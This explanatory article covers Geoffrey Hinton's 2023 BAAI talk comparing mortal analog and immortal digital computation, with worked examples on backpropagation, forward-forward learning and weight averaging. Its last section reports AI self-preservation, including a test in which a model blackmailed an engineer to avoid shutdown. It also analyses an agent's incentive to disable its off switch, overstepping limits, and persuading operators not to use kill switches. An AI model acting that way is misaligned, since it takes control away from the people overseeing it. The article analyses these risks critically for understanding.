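# Geoffrey Hinton's "Two Paths to Intelligence" talk at the 2023 BAAI conference

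## The Beijing talk and its two kinds of computation

"Two Paths to Intelligence" was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's closing talk at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on 10 June 2023. It compares two ways a physical system can learn. A brain learns on hardware that nobody can copy, so its knowledge is lost when it dies. Because a digital neural network runs on interchangeable machines, its knowledge can outlast any one of them, and many copies can learn at once. Hinton argued that the digital way is probably stronger, and that machines much more intelligent than people might therefore arrive soon. He did not know how people would keep control of them.

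Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, has worked on neural networks since 1972 and helped introduce backpropagation, the standard method of training them. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

Hinton had left Google about six weeks before the conference. He told an interviewer for the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he left at the end of April 2023 "because I was old", after working there half time for ten years, and used the occasion to warn about AI. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* puts the public announcement in early May. Hinton resigned partly to speak freely, as is often reported, but he also gave other reasons. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), published that same week, he said that at 75 he found technical work harder,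 that his praise for Google's conduct would be more credible from outside, and that he wanted to be rid of the self-censorship he thought inevitable in anyone who works for an organisation.

### The conference

BAAI, or Zhiyuan in Chinese, is a non-profit research laboratory. Its yearly conference draws so many famous people that it is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala", according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). The 2023 meeting took place in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. A deputy minister of science and technology and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening, and more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some online. China Policy gives the dates as 9 to 11 June, but Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) reports that the conference closed on 10 June, after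 two days.

The speakers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who opened a forum on AI safety, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who warned that AI could either raise living standards around the world or destroy civilisation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a co-winner of Hinton's Turing Award, told the conference that "we are nowhere near reaching human-level intelligence". Hinton spoke last and took nearly the opposite view. Synced reports that Altman appeared by video, but neither Synced nor China Policy specifies whether Hinton spoke by video or in person.

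Synced quotes several passages of Hinton's talk but reports his reasoning only in fragments, and its transcription has errors, such as "electrodes" where he evidently said "electorates". The abstract Hinton wrote for a lecture of the same title in Cambridge sixteen days earlier is a better source because it gives the whole argument in order. It appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

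### Neural networks, weights and backpropagation

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Hinton explained in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that when neurons "get enough input, they go ping". Most of that input is pings from other neurons. In an artificial network, each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. For example, if a unit receives inputs of 1 and 0.5 through weights of 2 and −3, the total is 0.5. If the second weight changes to −1, the same inputs give 1.5. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, and a large model has billions of them.

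Training is the search for good weights. Hinton described the usual method to Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he has a stake, after a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in late 2022. In his example, the network receives the pixels of a cat picture, passes activity forward through layers of units, and wrongly outputs "dog". Backpropagation then works backwards from the error through the same connections to find how each weight should change to bring the next answer closer to "cat". Over many examples, these small changes turn random weights into useful ones.

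The calculation behind it is the chain rule from calculus, and a network with only two weights is enough to show why hardware matters. An input $x$ passes through a weight $w_1$ to a middle unit, and the signal $w_1x$ passes through a second weight $w_2$ to give the output $y = w_2w_1x$. If the right answer was $t$ and the error is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, then the effect on the error of a small change in the first weight is

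$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = (y-t)\,w_2\,x.$$

The training program lowers $w_1$ a little if this quantity is positive and raises it if it is negative. The correction to the first weight contains the second weight, and in a deep network the correction depends on the behaviour of every unit between the weight and the output. This is why Hinton told Radical Ventures that backpropagation needs "a perfect model" of the forward pass. A digital computer provides such a model because each unit does exactly what the arithmetic prescribes. On a circuit whose parts behave in ways nobody has measured, the formula can push the weights in the wrong direction.

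### Mortal and immortal computation

According to the Cambridge abstract, engineers designed digital computers so that a person could tell them exactly what to do. This works only if the hardware follows instructions without error and every machine of a given type follows them identically. Such hardware requires precise fabrication and extra electricity, but it separates software from hardware, so one program, or one set of weights, gives the same results on any number of machines.

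Hinton asked whether a machine that learns needs this separation between software and hardware. A neural network learns its weights from examples instead of being given step-by-step instructions, so it could in principle learn weights that suit the quirks of the particular hardware it runs on. Analog circuits make this idea attractive because they can multiply and add directly, while a digital chip has to carry out these operations bit by bit. In an analog circuit, a weight can be a conductance (how easily current flows through a component) and an input can be a voltage. The resulting current is the product of the two, and currents that meet on one wire add together.

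No two analog components are quite alike. If a connection on one chip passes 10 per cent more current than its setting implies, learning will compensate. A network that needs an effective weight of 1 will settle on a setting of about 0.91. But if that setting is copied to a second chip, where the matching connection passes 10 per cent less current than it should, the effective weight will be about 0.82. With billions of connections, each wrong by a different amount, the copied network may be useless.

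Hinton named the two kinds of computation in section 9 of his December 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm, a learning method that doesn't use backpropagation. Kleiner (2024) quotes his definitions in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*. If a system learns weights by exploiting the peculiarities of its hardware, those weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", and the computation they perform is mortal because "it dies with the hardware". Computation is immortal if the same program or weights can run on a different physical copy of the machine, since "the knowledge does not die when the hardware dies".

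Kleiner, a mathematical philosopher in Munich, has tried to define the distinction precisely. Every ordinary processor has a fixed set of basic operations that all chips of its type are guaranteed to perform. He defines a computation as immortal if it can be built entirely from some such set, and mortal if it can't. He also points out that Hinton's text allows two readings. Mortal computation might be ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer knows, or it might be something a standard computer cannot do even in principle, because it relies on physical properties that the theory of such machines does not cover.

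The difference matters a good deal for Kleiner's subject, consciousness, but much less for Hinton's argument, which requires only that nobody can, in practice, transfer the knowledge in one device to another. Hinton thought this plainly true of brains. He told Radical Ventures that anyone who wanted to upload a person would have to record the strength of every connection, the wiring, the transmission delays, and how each neuron responds given its recent activity and the chemicals in its local blood supply. He called that "impossible". Strictly, his list describes a hopelessly large measurement task rather than one forbidden by a law of nature, but that is enough for his argument.

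A company that sells mortal computers also cannot write a program once and send it to a billion machines. It has to train each one, which Hinton compared to "having a billion toddlers". As an example of a use, he described a toaster with the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It would cost a few dollars, run on a few watts, and start out very stupid.

### The energy comparison

Hinton's figures are approximate. He told The Spectator that the brain runs on "about 30 watts" and has about 100 trillion connections. In a public interview that appears in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he spoke of "megawatts" for large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One megawatt would power about 33,000 brains. He hoped mortal hardware could run a network of a trillion weights on a few watts,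 but no such machine existed yet.

Digital computers use much of their energy to move data. Ororbia and Friston (2023) note in *Mortal Computation* that carrying data between a processor and a separate memory chip takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing the arithmetic on it. A network with billions of weights has to move data this way constantly. A brain, or an analog chip that computes inside its own memory, uses each weight where it is stored.

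Comparing 30 watts with megawatts is not quite fair, because the 30 watts run one brain, while the megawatts may train a model that millions of people will use. Energy used over a period of learning is a fairer measure. Ororbia and Friston give 1,287 megawatt-hours for the training of GPT-3. A brain at 30 watts uses a little over 5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so the training run used about as much energy as 245 brains do in that time. The brain's advantage is still large, but far smaller than the 33,000 to one between a megawatt and 30 watts. The training also has to happen only once, however many copies of the model then run, though running them uses more energy.

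### How Hinton changed his mind

Hinton told the Beijing audience that he had begun investigating mortal computation to run large language models, and especially to train them, on much less energy. At that stage he advocated the approach. He had believed for about fifty years that making artificial networks more like the brain would make them work better, and low-power analog hardware was a further step in that direction.

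The work on analog computation and saving energy led him to the opposite conclusion, that digital systems trained by backpropagation might be better than brains. In October 2023 he described this "epiphany" of that spring to a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, recorded by CBMM (2023). He told the same story in the Digital Watch interview seven months later, and dated the change to the beginning of 2023. The deciding factor was that many identical copies of a digital model can study different data and pool what they learn, which brains cannot do. Google's language model PaLM was also on his mind; he told The Spectator that it had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny.

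This reversal did not change the analog path's energy advantage, but Hinton thought the digital path's benefits outweighed the extra power it uses. He suggested to the MIT panel that digital intelligence needed too much energy ever to have evolved, so people had to build it. Ororbia and Friston, who also work on mortal computation, argue instead that it may be a necessary step towards artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), partly because it saves energy and partly because they tie intelligence to a body that has to keep itself in existence. But they are proposing a programme for future research, and saving energy does not by itself answer Hinton's point about how much a system can learn when power is plentiful.

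Synced's summary somewhat obscures this turn. It describes Hinton as presenting the forward-forward algorithm and mortal computing as a promising way to run enormous networks on minimal power, so a reader could mistake the talk for a proposal. In the Cambridge abstract, the same material serves as the weaker side of the comparison.

### The argument in outline

The first four steps come from the Cambridge abstract, and the fifth from Hinton's words in Beijing as Synced quotes them. Synced does not mention the third step's pooling of knowledge between copies, but Hinton very likely discussed it, given the talk's title.

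1. Digital computers keep software separate from hardware. This takes a lot of energy and precise manufacture, but it lets exactly the same computation run on many machines.
2. A computer that learns could give up the separation and exploit the quirks of cheap, low-power analog hardware, as brains do with theirs. What it learned would then be lost when the hardware failed.
3. Mortal systems can pass on knowledge only when one learns to imitate the outputs of another, which is slow. Identical digital copies can look at different data and share the results efficiently by averaging their weight changes.
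4. Digital systems can also use backpropagation, which works far better in very large networks than any learning method yet found for analog hardware. So large-scale digital computation is probably much better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.
5. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people in nearly every field, may therefore come much sooner than Hinton used to think. He knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controls something much more intelligent, and so he feared that people would lose control.

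## How each kind of system learns and shares its knowledge

### Why analog hardware cannot run backpropagation

Small differences between analog parts can reverse a backpropagation correction. Suppose a unit feeds two others through connections set to 1 and −1.05, and more activity in either of those two would raise the error by the same amount. Based on the settings, the first unit's total effect on the error is 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so it should become more active. But if the first connection passes 10 per cent more current than its setting implies and the second passes 10 per cent less, the real weights are 1.1 and −0.945. The total is then +0.155, so the unit should become less active. In a deep network, mistakes like this also affect the corrections for every layer below.

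An engineer might try to send the error backwards through the physical connections, since these embody the true weights. Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning*, explain why this is hard. Two-way connections can be difficult to build on brain-like chips, the chip has to store every unit's activity until the error comes back, and the backward pass is a different computation from the forward one. Hinton made similar points about the brain in old University of Toronto lecture slides: neurons send spikes instead of precise numbers, they would need two kinds of signal, and they lack matching connections in both directions.

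Learning by trial and error needs no model of the hardware. Hinton described the simplest version to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. It makes one weight slightly bigger, runs a few hundred images through the network, and keeps the change if the answers improve. He called this "completely hopeless" for large networks because the experiment has to be repeated for each weight. Backpropagation finds the corrections for all the weights together, so with a billion connections it is about a billion times faster.

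Nudging all the weights at once looks like a way out, but the nudges interfere with each other. Let $g_i$ be the true effect of weight $i$ on the error, and move every weight up or down by a small amount $\varepsilon$, with random signs $s_i = \pm 1$. The error changes by about $\varepsilon\sum_j g_j s_j$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and multiplying by $s_i$ gives an estimate of the effect of weight $i$:

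$$\hat g_i = g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j s_j s_i.$$

The first term is the answer, and the rest is noise from all the other weights. The noise averages to zero over many trials, but its variance, $\sum_{j\neq i} g_j^2$, grows with the number of weights. If $n$ weights matter about equally, the noise is roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the signal, which is a factor of a million for a trillion weights. Averaging $k$ trials shrinks the noise only by $\sqrt{k}$, so it takes about $n$ trials to bring it down to the size of the signal. That is as many as testing the weights one by one. (Real weights don't all matter equally, and the estimates are better than this for the few that matter most.)

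### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton's December 2022 proposal gives each layer its own task, so that no error has to travel back through the network. The network makes one forward pass on real data and another on false data. With handwritten digits, the real data can be an image that includes its correct label in a few corner pixels, and the false data can be the same image with a wrong label. Each layer learns to have high activity for real data and low activity for false data. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as, in effect, fitting a sequence of shallow networks instead of a single deep one.

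Hinton's measure of a layer's activity is its "goodness", the sum of its units' squared activities. The layer turns this into a probability that the input is real:

$$p(\text{real}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j y_j^2 - \theta\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ and $\theta$ is a threshold. With a threshold of 2, a layer whose three units have activities of 1, 1 and 1 has a goodness of 3 and a probability of 0.73. Activities of 1, 0.5 and 0 give a goodness of 1.25 and a probability of 0.32. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the loss that each layer minimises as $-\log\sigma(G^+-\theta)-\log\sigma(\theta-G^-)$, where $G^+$ is the goodness for real data and $G^-$ the goodness for false data. The loss is small only when the first is well above the threshold and the second well below it.

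This suits analog hardware because the correction uses only quantities that a chip can measure within the layer. For a real input, the weight from input $x_i$ to an active unit $j$ should change in proportion to $(1-p)\,y_j x_i$. If the connection passes 10 per cent more current than its setting implies, the ideal correction is 10 per cent larger but has the same sign, so the layer still learns in the right direction without any model of the layers above it.

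Hinton also had to stop each layer from copying the one before. The network rescales a layer's activities to a fixed length before passing them on, so the next layer receives the pattern of activity but not the goodness. To classify a new digit, the network can run once with each of the ten labels and choose the one with the highest total goodness. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) lists these repeated passes among the method's drawbacks, along with its sensitivity to the learning rate and the threshold.

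### How far the alternatives have scaled

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton reported a test error of 1.37 per cent for a forward-forward network, about the same as the 1.4 per cent typical of a plain network trained with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, forward-forward networks had error rates of 41 to 46 per cent, compared with 37 to 39 per cent for similar backpropagation networks. *The Cascaded Forward Algorithm for Neural Network Training* (2023) reproduced the method and reported somewhat higher errors of 2.02 per cent on MNIST and 46.03 per cent on CIFAR-10.

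*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), which Hinton co-wrote, had already tested an earlier alternative, target propagation, and also found a bigger gap on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. An algorithm that does well on digits may do much worse on harder tasks.

By 2026 the forward-forward family had nearly caught up with backpropagation on small photographs. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) reports 91.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the same network design, backpropagation was 2.4 percentage points better on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points better on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Larger images are harder. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) describes the first forward-forward network trained successfully on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand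 classes. It got 51.58 per cent right on the first guess.

Chen's method reached only 49.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and Chen took this as a sign of a ceiling. But part of that limit came from Chen's design. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, reached 73.01 per cent on the same test by having each layer take account of which features occur together. Full backpropagation still scored more than 14 points higher. When they allowed backpropagation within blocks of layers but not between them, accuracy rose to 83.98 per cent and the gap fell to 3.6 points.

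Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the gap grows with depth. All the layers learn at once, so each has to fit inputs that keep changing as the layers below it change. Representations of different inputs also tend to become more alike in deeper layers, which leaves those layers less to learn from. The first explanation rests on an upper bound on the remaining error. Wu and colleagues proved this bound only for weights near their starting values, but an experiment showed the predicted plateau.

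Yousefiramandi (2026), in *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, tested another explanation, that later layers stop learning once earlier layers can separate right labels from wrong ones. This happens in versions that add up goodness across layers. Fixing it made the deepest part of one network up to 45 times better at separating the labels, but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The design of the network mattered far more. On a standard image network, plain forward-forward scored 29.85 per cent and backpropagation scored 90.08 per cent. On a network designed for forward-forward, the plain method reached 89.03 per cent.

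These experiments all ran on digital computers, so they test the learning rule but not the cheap analog hardware that motivated it. Most of the networks are also convolutional, so they apply one set of weights at every position in an image. A chip with separate analog parts for each position could not keep those weights exactly equal. The results probably make mortal computation look better than tests on a real analog chip would.

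Predictive coding is another candidate besides forward-forward. Its units learn from local errors in predicting each other's activity, and Ororbia and colleagues report that it has matched backpropagation on some complex networks. It can closely approximate backpropagation's corrections, but it needs many rounds of adjustment for each example. Wu and colleagues note that practical versions sometimes drop those rounds to save computation.

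Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, objected in May 2023 that failing to find a good analog algorithm does not show that none exists. He is right, and the brain strengthens his objection because it learns on analog hardware. Hinton told Mounk that nobody knows how the brain determines which connections to strengthen, and that it may use a method that differs from backpropagation and learns faster.

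If neuroscientists found the brain's learning rule, the discovery would probably help both paths, because programmers could try the rule on digital machines, where the results could still be copied. It would favour mortal hardware only if the rule depended on physical effects that take a great deal of computation to simulate. Hinton also worded his claim more carefully than the objection suggests. He compared backpropagation with the analog methods "yet found", which is a fair basis for a forecast about the near future but weak evidence about what is possible.

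### Teaching by distillation

A mortal system cannot transfer its weights to another system, so it shares what it has learned through distillation. A student network receives the same input as a teacher and adjusts its own weights until its outputs match the teacher's. If the teacher gives each possible answer $k$ a probability $q_k$ and the student gives it $p_k$, training reduces $-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The student can have entirely different hardware and weights, because only the outputs have to match.

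A student network can also learn from the probabilities its teacher gives to wrong answers. Hinton used the example of a picture of a BMW in *Living with Alien Beings*, a lecture at Queen's University in Canada that a published summary dates to January 2026. A good teacher network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the student learns something about what cars are like from the difference. A language model produces about 32,000 such probabilities for every token (a word or part of a word).

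People get much less from each other, because a listener hears the word a speaker chose but not the probabilities of the other words the speaker might have chosen. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, or about 6 bits a word. This is why he called education "a slow and painful process" in the abstract published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But the 100-bit limit comes from human speech, not mortality. An analog computer with readable outputs could give a student all 32,000 probabilities, so a society of mortal machines might teach much faster than people do.

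### Averaging weight changes

Identical digital copies don't have to teach each other, because they can all apply the average of the changes that each worked out from its own data:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i.$$

Here $w$ is the set of all the weights, $g_i$ is the gradient that copy $i$ found (the effect of each weight on the error in that copy's data), $n$ is the number of copies, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The copies are still identical afterwards, so they can repeat the process. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, credits this method for chatbots' ability to learn "thousands of times more than any one person". At Queen's he compared it to a thousand students who take one course each and end up knowing all thousand courses.

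Averaging works only if a given weight has the same effect in every copy. In the earlier example, a connection passes 10 per cent too much current on one analog chip, and the matching connection passes 10 per cent too little on another. An effective weight of 1 therefore needs a setting of 0.91 on the first chip and 1.11 on the second. Averaging gives both chips a setting of 1.01, which produces effective weights of 1.11 on the first and 0.91 on the second, so neither chip works correctly any more.

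Averaging connection strengths works less well the more two chips differ. If unit 1 detects vertical edges on one chip and horizontal edges on the other, while unit 2 does the opposite, averaging leaves each unit with a mixture of both jobs. Two brains don't even have matching connections to average.

The formula also shows a limit that Hinton's comparison with students omits. Because the sum is divided by $n$, something that only one copy in a thousand has seen enters the average at a thousandth of its strength. A larger $\eta$ can make up for this, and up to a point a thousand copies can learn nearly a thousand times as fast as one. Beyond that point, increasing $\eta$ makes the steps overshoot, and extra copies mostly reduce the noise in an average that is already good enough.

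### How much an exchange is worth

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, sends $1.6\times10^{13}$ bits, or two terabytes, in one exchange. At 100 bits a sentence, that equals 160 billion sentences. Speaking one every five seconds without a break would take about 25,000 years. Hinton gives a rounder figure in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, "of the order of a trillion bits", or about one bit per weight.

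Very few of those bits are new knowledge. A copy computes its changes from the weights that all the copies already share and the data it has just read, so the changes cannot contain more new information than the data did. If it has read a million words at 6 bits each, at most 6 million of the 16 trillion bits it sends are new information. Sending the text would take far fewer bits, but sharing the changes gives every other copy the effect of reading the million words without having to process them. Six million bits is still 60,000 times what a person conveys in a sentence, so the advantage Hinton describes is real, but the ratio of 160 billion greatly exaggerates it.

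### Stored knowledge and the cost of acquiring it

Hinton also cites how much models know as evidence for the digital path. In an exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduces, he told the broadcaster Scott Pelley that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet knew far more than any person. He took this to suggest that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

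The first part of the claim holds up, at least for knowledge that comes in words. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained small models on random data until they could store no more, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure holds for much larger models, a trillion weights can store $3.6\times10^{12}$ bits. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for forty years takes in about 290 million words. At 6 bits per word, someone who remembered them all would store less than two billion bits, and the model has room for about 2,000 times as much. This count leaves out everything people learn by seeing, touching and moving, which may occupy much of the brain.

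The second part doesn't follow, for a reason Hinton gave Mounk. A person lives for only about two billion seconds but has more than enough connections, while a large model has trillions of examples and must fit what it learns into comparatively few connections. Knowledge per connection therefore measures how compactly a system stores what it knows, and a brain has little need to store knowledge compactly. Knowledge per example is a better measure of learning, and people look much stronger on it. A model that reads ten trillion words has seen about 34,000 times as much text as the person in the example above, who became fluent long before the forty years were up.

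Huszár bases his other objection on this gap, arguing that having many copies helps little if each copy learns little from an experience. The reply is that a very large number of copies can still learn a lot together, provided there is enough to learn from. Text has been plentiful so far, and some systems make their own data. Hinton's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. He expects language models to do something similar by reasoning about their own beliefs and correcting those that conflict. He thinks mathematics suits this well because a system can make conjectures and then try to prove them.

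In all his examples, another attempt takes little time or effort. But much of what people want to know comes from slow experiments with few results, and the objection still applies to those. If a thousand copies of a model all read the only report of a clinical trial, they compute the same change to the weights, so the average is what one copy would have learned alone.

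## Why Hinton feared that control would be lost

Systems that learn better than brains may become more intelligent than people, but that alone does not make them dangerous. Hinton's warning also depended on claims about what such systems would try to do, whether anyone could stop them, and whether they would arrive soon enough to matter to his audience.

### How soon

According to Synced, Hinton said in Beijing that his main contribution was "just to say" that superintelligence might come much sooner than he used to think. Huszár reported a range of 5 to 20 years from the talks Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. According to Analytics India Magazine, his previous estimate was 30 to 50 years, so the expected dates had moved from the second half of the century to between 2028 and 2043.

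His later forecasts are roughly similar but not fully consistent. In his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, he gave an even chance that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years. By 2025 he saw "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less", according to PPC Land, a trade publication. Stellar Moments' summary of a January 2026 BBC interview also gives about ten years. An even chance by 2044 leaves half the probability beyond the end of his 2023 range, which is odd if he meant that range to cover most of the possibilities. He may have been using different thresholds, since "smarter than us" is a less demanding standard than superintelligence.

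Hinton doesn't claim that his forecasts are very precise. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) reports that he compares predicting AI to driving in fog. If 100 yards of fog removes 99 per cent of the light from a car ahead, 200 yards removes 99.99 per cent, so a car that is easy to see at one distance is invisible at twice the distance. He thinks AI is fairly predictable a year or two ahead but hardly predictable ten years ahead. He has been wrong in both directions. Around 2015 he would have said that a chatbot able to answer any question was 30 years away. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he later admitted he was wrong "by about a factor of three".

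By 2026, AI was advancing quickly in mathematics. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that an AI proved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's theorems on the day of a talk Hinton gave in New York in late May, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. Hinton saw this as a landmark. He predicted that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade, but thought it might take up to 20 years to match Albert Einstein. No system was yet much more intelligent than people in nearly every field, but the early part of Hinton's range for when one would be no longer seemed far-fetched.

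### From intelligence to a wish for control

In Beijing Hinton said that bad actors would want superintelligence to manipulate electorates and win wars, and that some were already using AI this way. This danger is separate from losing control, since a dictator could win a war with a machine that stays obedient. Fortune later quoted him on the "big distinction" between misuse and "the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor". Misuse still makes loss of control harder to prevent, because careful developers cannot stop others from being careless. Hinton also expects the builders of battle robots to give them a drive to survive.

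Hinton's fear that AI systems would seek control rested on a premise about subgoals. Synced does not quote this premise from the Beijing talk, but Hinton had explained it about five weeks earlier at an MIT Technology Review event that Brown describes. His "big worry" there was that someone would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals. A subgoal is an intermediate step, such as getting to an airport in order to travel to America, and a useful AI agent has to work out such steps for itself. Gaining more control is "a very general subgoal" because it is useful for nearly any goal, Hinton says in Rothman (2023), *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*. Staying in existence is another general subgoal, because a system that is switched off cannot finish its task.

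Learning quickly does not by itself make a system seek control. A chess program can beat every human player without having any use for power outside the game. Hinton accepts that a system can be intelligent without being an agent. In a 2026 podcast quoted in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he described a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, to build systems that predict and advise but "do nothing on their own in the physical world". Such a system could have all the advantages of digital learning, including shared weights, without having any plan of its own that control would help it carry out.

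For systems that do act, a small calculation shows what the premise requires. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a job if nobody interrupts it, and a 5 per cent chance that its operator will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Disabling the switch raises this to 0.9. If the agent's objective counts only finished jobs, disabling the switch is the better choice, however harmless the job is. But suppose the objective also counts interference with the switch as a loss, worth $c$ finished jobs. With $q$ for the chance of interruption and $p$ for the chance of success without one, the agent gains from disabling the switch only if

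$$qp > c.$$

In the example $qp$ is 0.045, so even a modest $c$ is enough to protect the switch. Hinton's premise therefore holds for systems that choose actions by their results, can foresee what control would bring them, and place too little value on staying within limits. Companies want the first two properties because they make agents useful. People disagree about whether anyone can reliably make $c$ large enough, and whether that penalty will still work when a much more capable system finds ways to gain control that nobody thought to penalise.

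### What models have done

Hinton's usual evidence for the subgoal premise is a test in which a language model learned that an engineer might switch it off. The model could also read emails suggesting that the engineer was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal this. The testers had supplied both the shutdown threat and the emails, so the result shows that a model can blackmail someone, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

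Hinton's explanation of the blackmail also conflates two causes. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said that the model learned the behaviour from text on the internet, and also that it worked out that blackmail would keep it running. Imitation alone could produce the threat, since many stories are about blackmail or machines that resist being shut down. The two causes call for different remedies. Developers might remove an imitated habit by choosing the training text more carefully, as Hinton recommends when he objects to training models on the diaries of serial killers. A conclusion that the model worked out would be harder to remove, because a capable system could reach it again from its goals.

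An agent could also overstep its limits without seeking control. Suppose testers tell a model that it is in a simulation and ask it to break into a computer, but a mistake has connected it to the real internet. If the model has good evidence that the target is real and carries on anyway, it is giving too much weight to the task and too little to the limits on it. A real case like this would support the part of Hinton's argument about badly weighted goals, but it would support the part about deception only if the model also tried to hide what it had done.

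### Persuasion

In Beijing, Hinton was most concerned that superintelligent systems would become extremely good at deceiving people. A skilled deceiver, he said, "can get people to perform whatever actions you like". As an example, he said that someone could invade a building in Washington without going there, by convincing a crowd that they were saving democracy. He later told Zhao that he was thinking of Donald Trump and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

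He uses the same point against kill switches, which Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had suggested as a safeguard. He argues that a much smarter system would persuade the person in charge of the switch not to use it by explaining that this would cut off the electricity and starve the world. But developers could give the switch to people who never see the system's messages, or make it automatic. The Capitol example also gives his argument limited support, since the attack failed to keep the president in office. It shows that speech can lead to physical action at a distance, but the speaker was a sitting president with millions of followers who already trusted him, so it does not show that intelligence alone can produce that kind of influence.

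Hinton thinks AI is already persuasive without such a following. In July 2025 he told Digital Watch that language models were "very good at persuading people to do things", and in the interview Zhao published that December he said AI was "almost as good as people" at it. He gave no measurements for either claim. A machine that persuades as well as a person would still be far from able to talk a trained operator into ignoring an order.

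Hinton had warned at the MIT Technology Review event that people manipulated by AI "won't realize what's going on". In his own example, however, the crowd in Washington knew that someone was trying to persuade them but did not see that the story was false.

### The missing examples

Hinton ended by saying that he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controls something much more intelligent. A day earlier at the same conference, the physicist Max Tegmark had said that mammoths and Neanderthals lost control when they had to deal with a more intelligent species.

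Hinton's condition that the gap in intelligence be large rules out obvious counterexamples, such as a company whose staff are cleverer than its boss, but it also leaves very few cases to learn from. Nearly all of them involve people and other animals, and no other animal designed people or chose what they would care about. If careful design could keep a more intelligent system under control, the historical record would look the same. The lack of examples is a good reason to ask for strong evidence that such systems can be controlled before building them, but it is not much evidence that control is impossible.

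Hinton's own hopes in Beijing relied on this difference. Because people build these systems, he said, they may lack the "competitive aggressive goals that hominids have". He called this a "fairly small advantage", and he was right to give it little weight, because the subgoal argument does not depend on aggression. An agent with no hostility could still gain by disabling its off switch. By 2026 he was also less sure that AI would escape the effects of competition. Lichtenberg describes him telling an audience that rivalry between bands of chimps had made human nature fiercely tribal, and that the race between companies to build the most capable AI would probably produce beings that "aren't nice" to people.

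He also hoped that developers could give AI ethical principles, and that young researchers like those in the audience would find a way to have superintelligence "without them taking control". He later told Zhao that the principles posed a difficulty because human values conflict, so asking AI to align with them is like asking for a line parallel to two lines at right angles. This is a real problem for an AI that has to take sides in a war, which was his example. It is less of a problem for preventing a takeover, because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that they don't want one. Hinton made this point in the same interview, saying that no government wants AI to take control.

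### LeCun's opposing case

Yann LeCun, who had spoken by video the day before Hinton, argued that language models were too limited to become superintelligent and that engineers could make their successors safe. PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023) provides a rough transcript of his talk.

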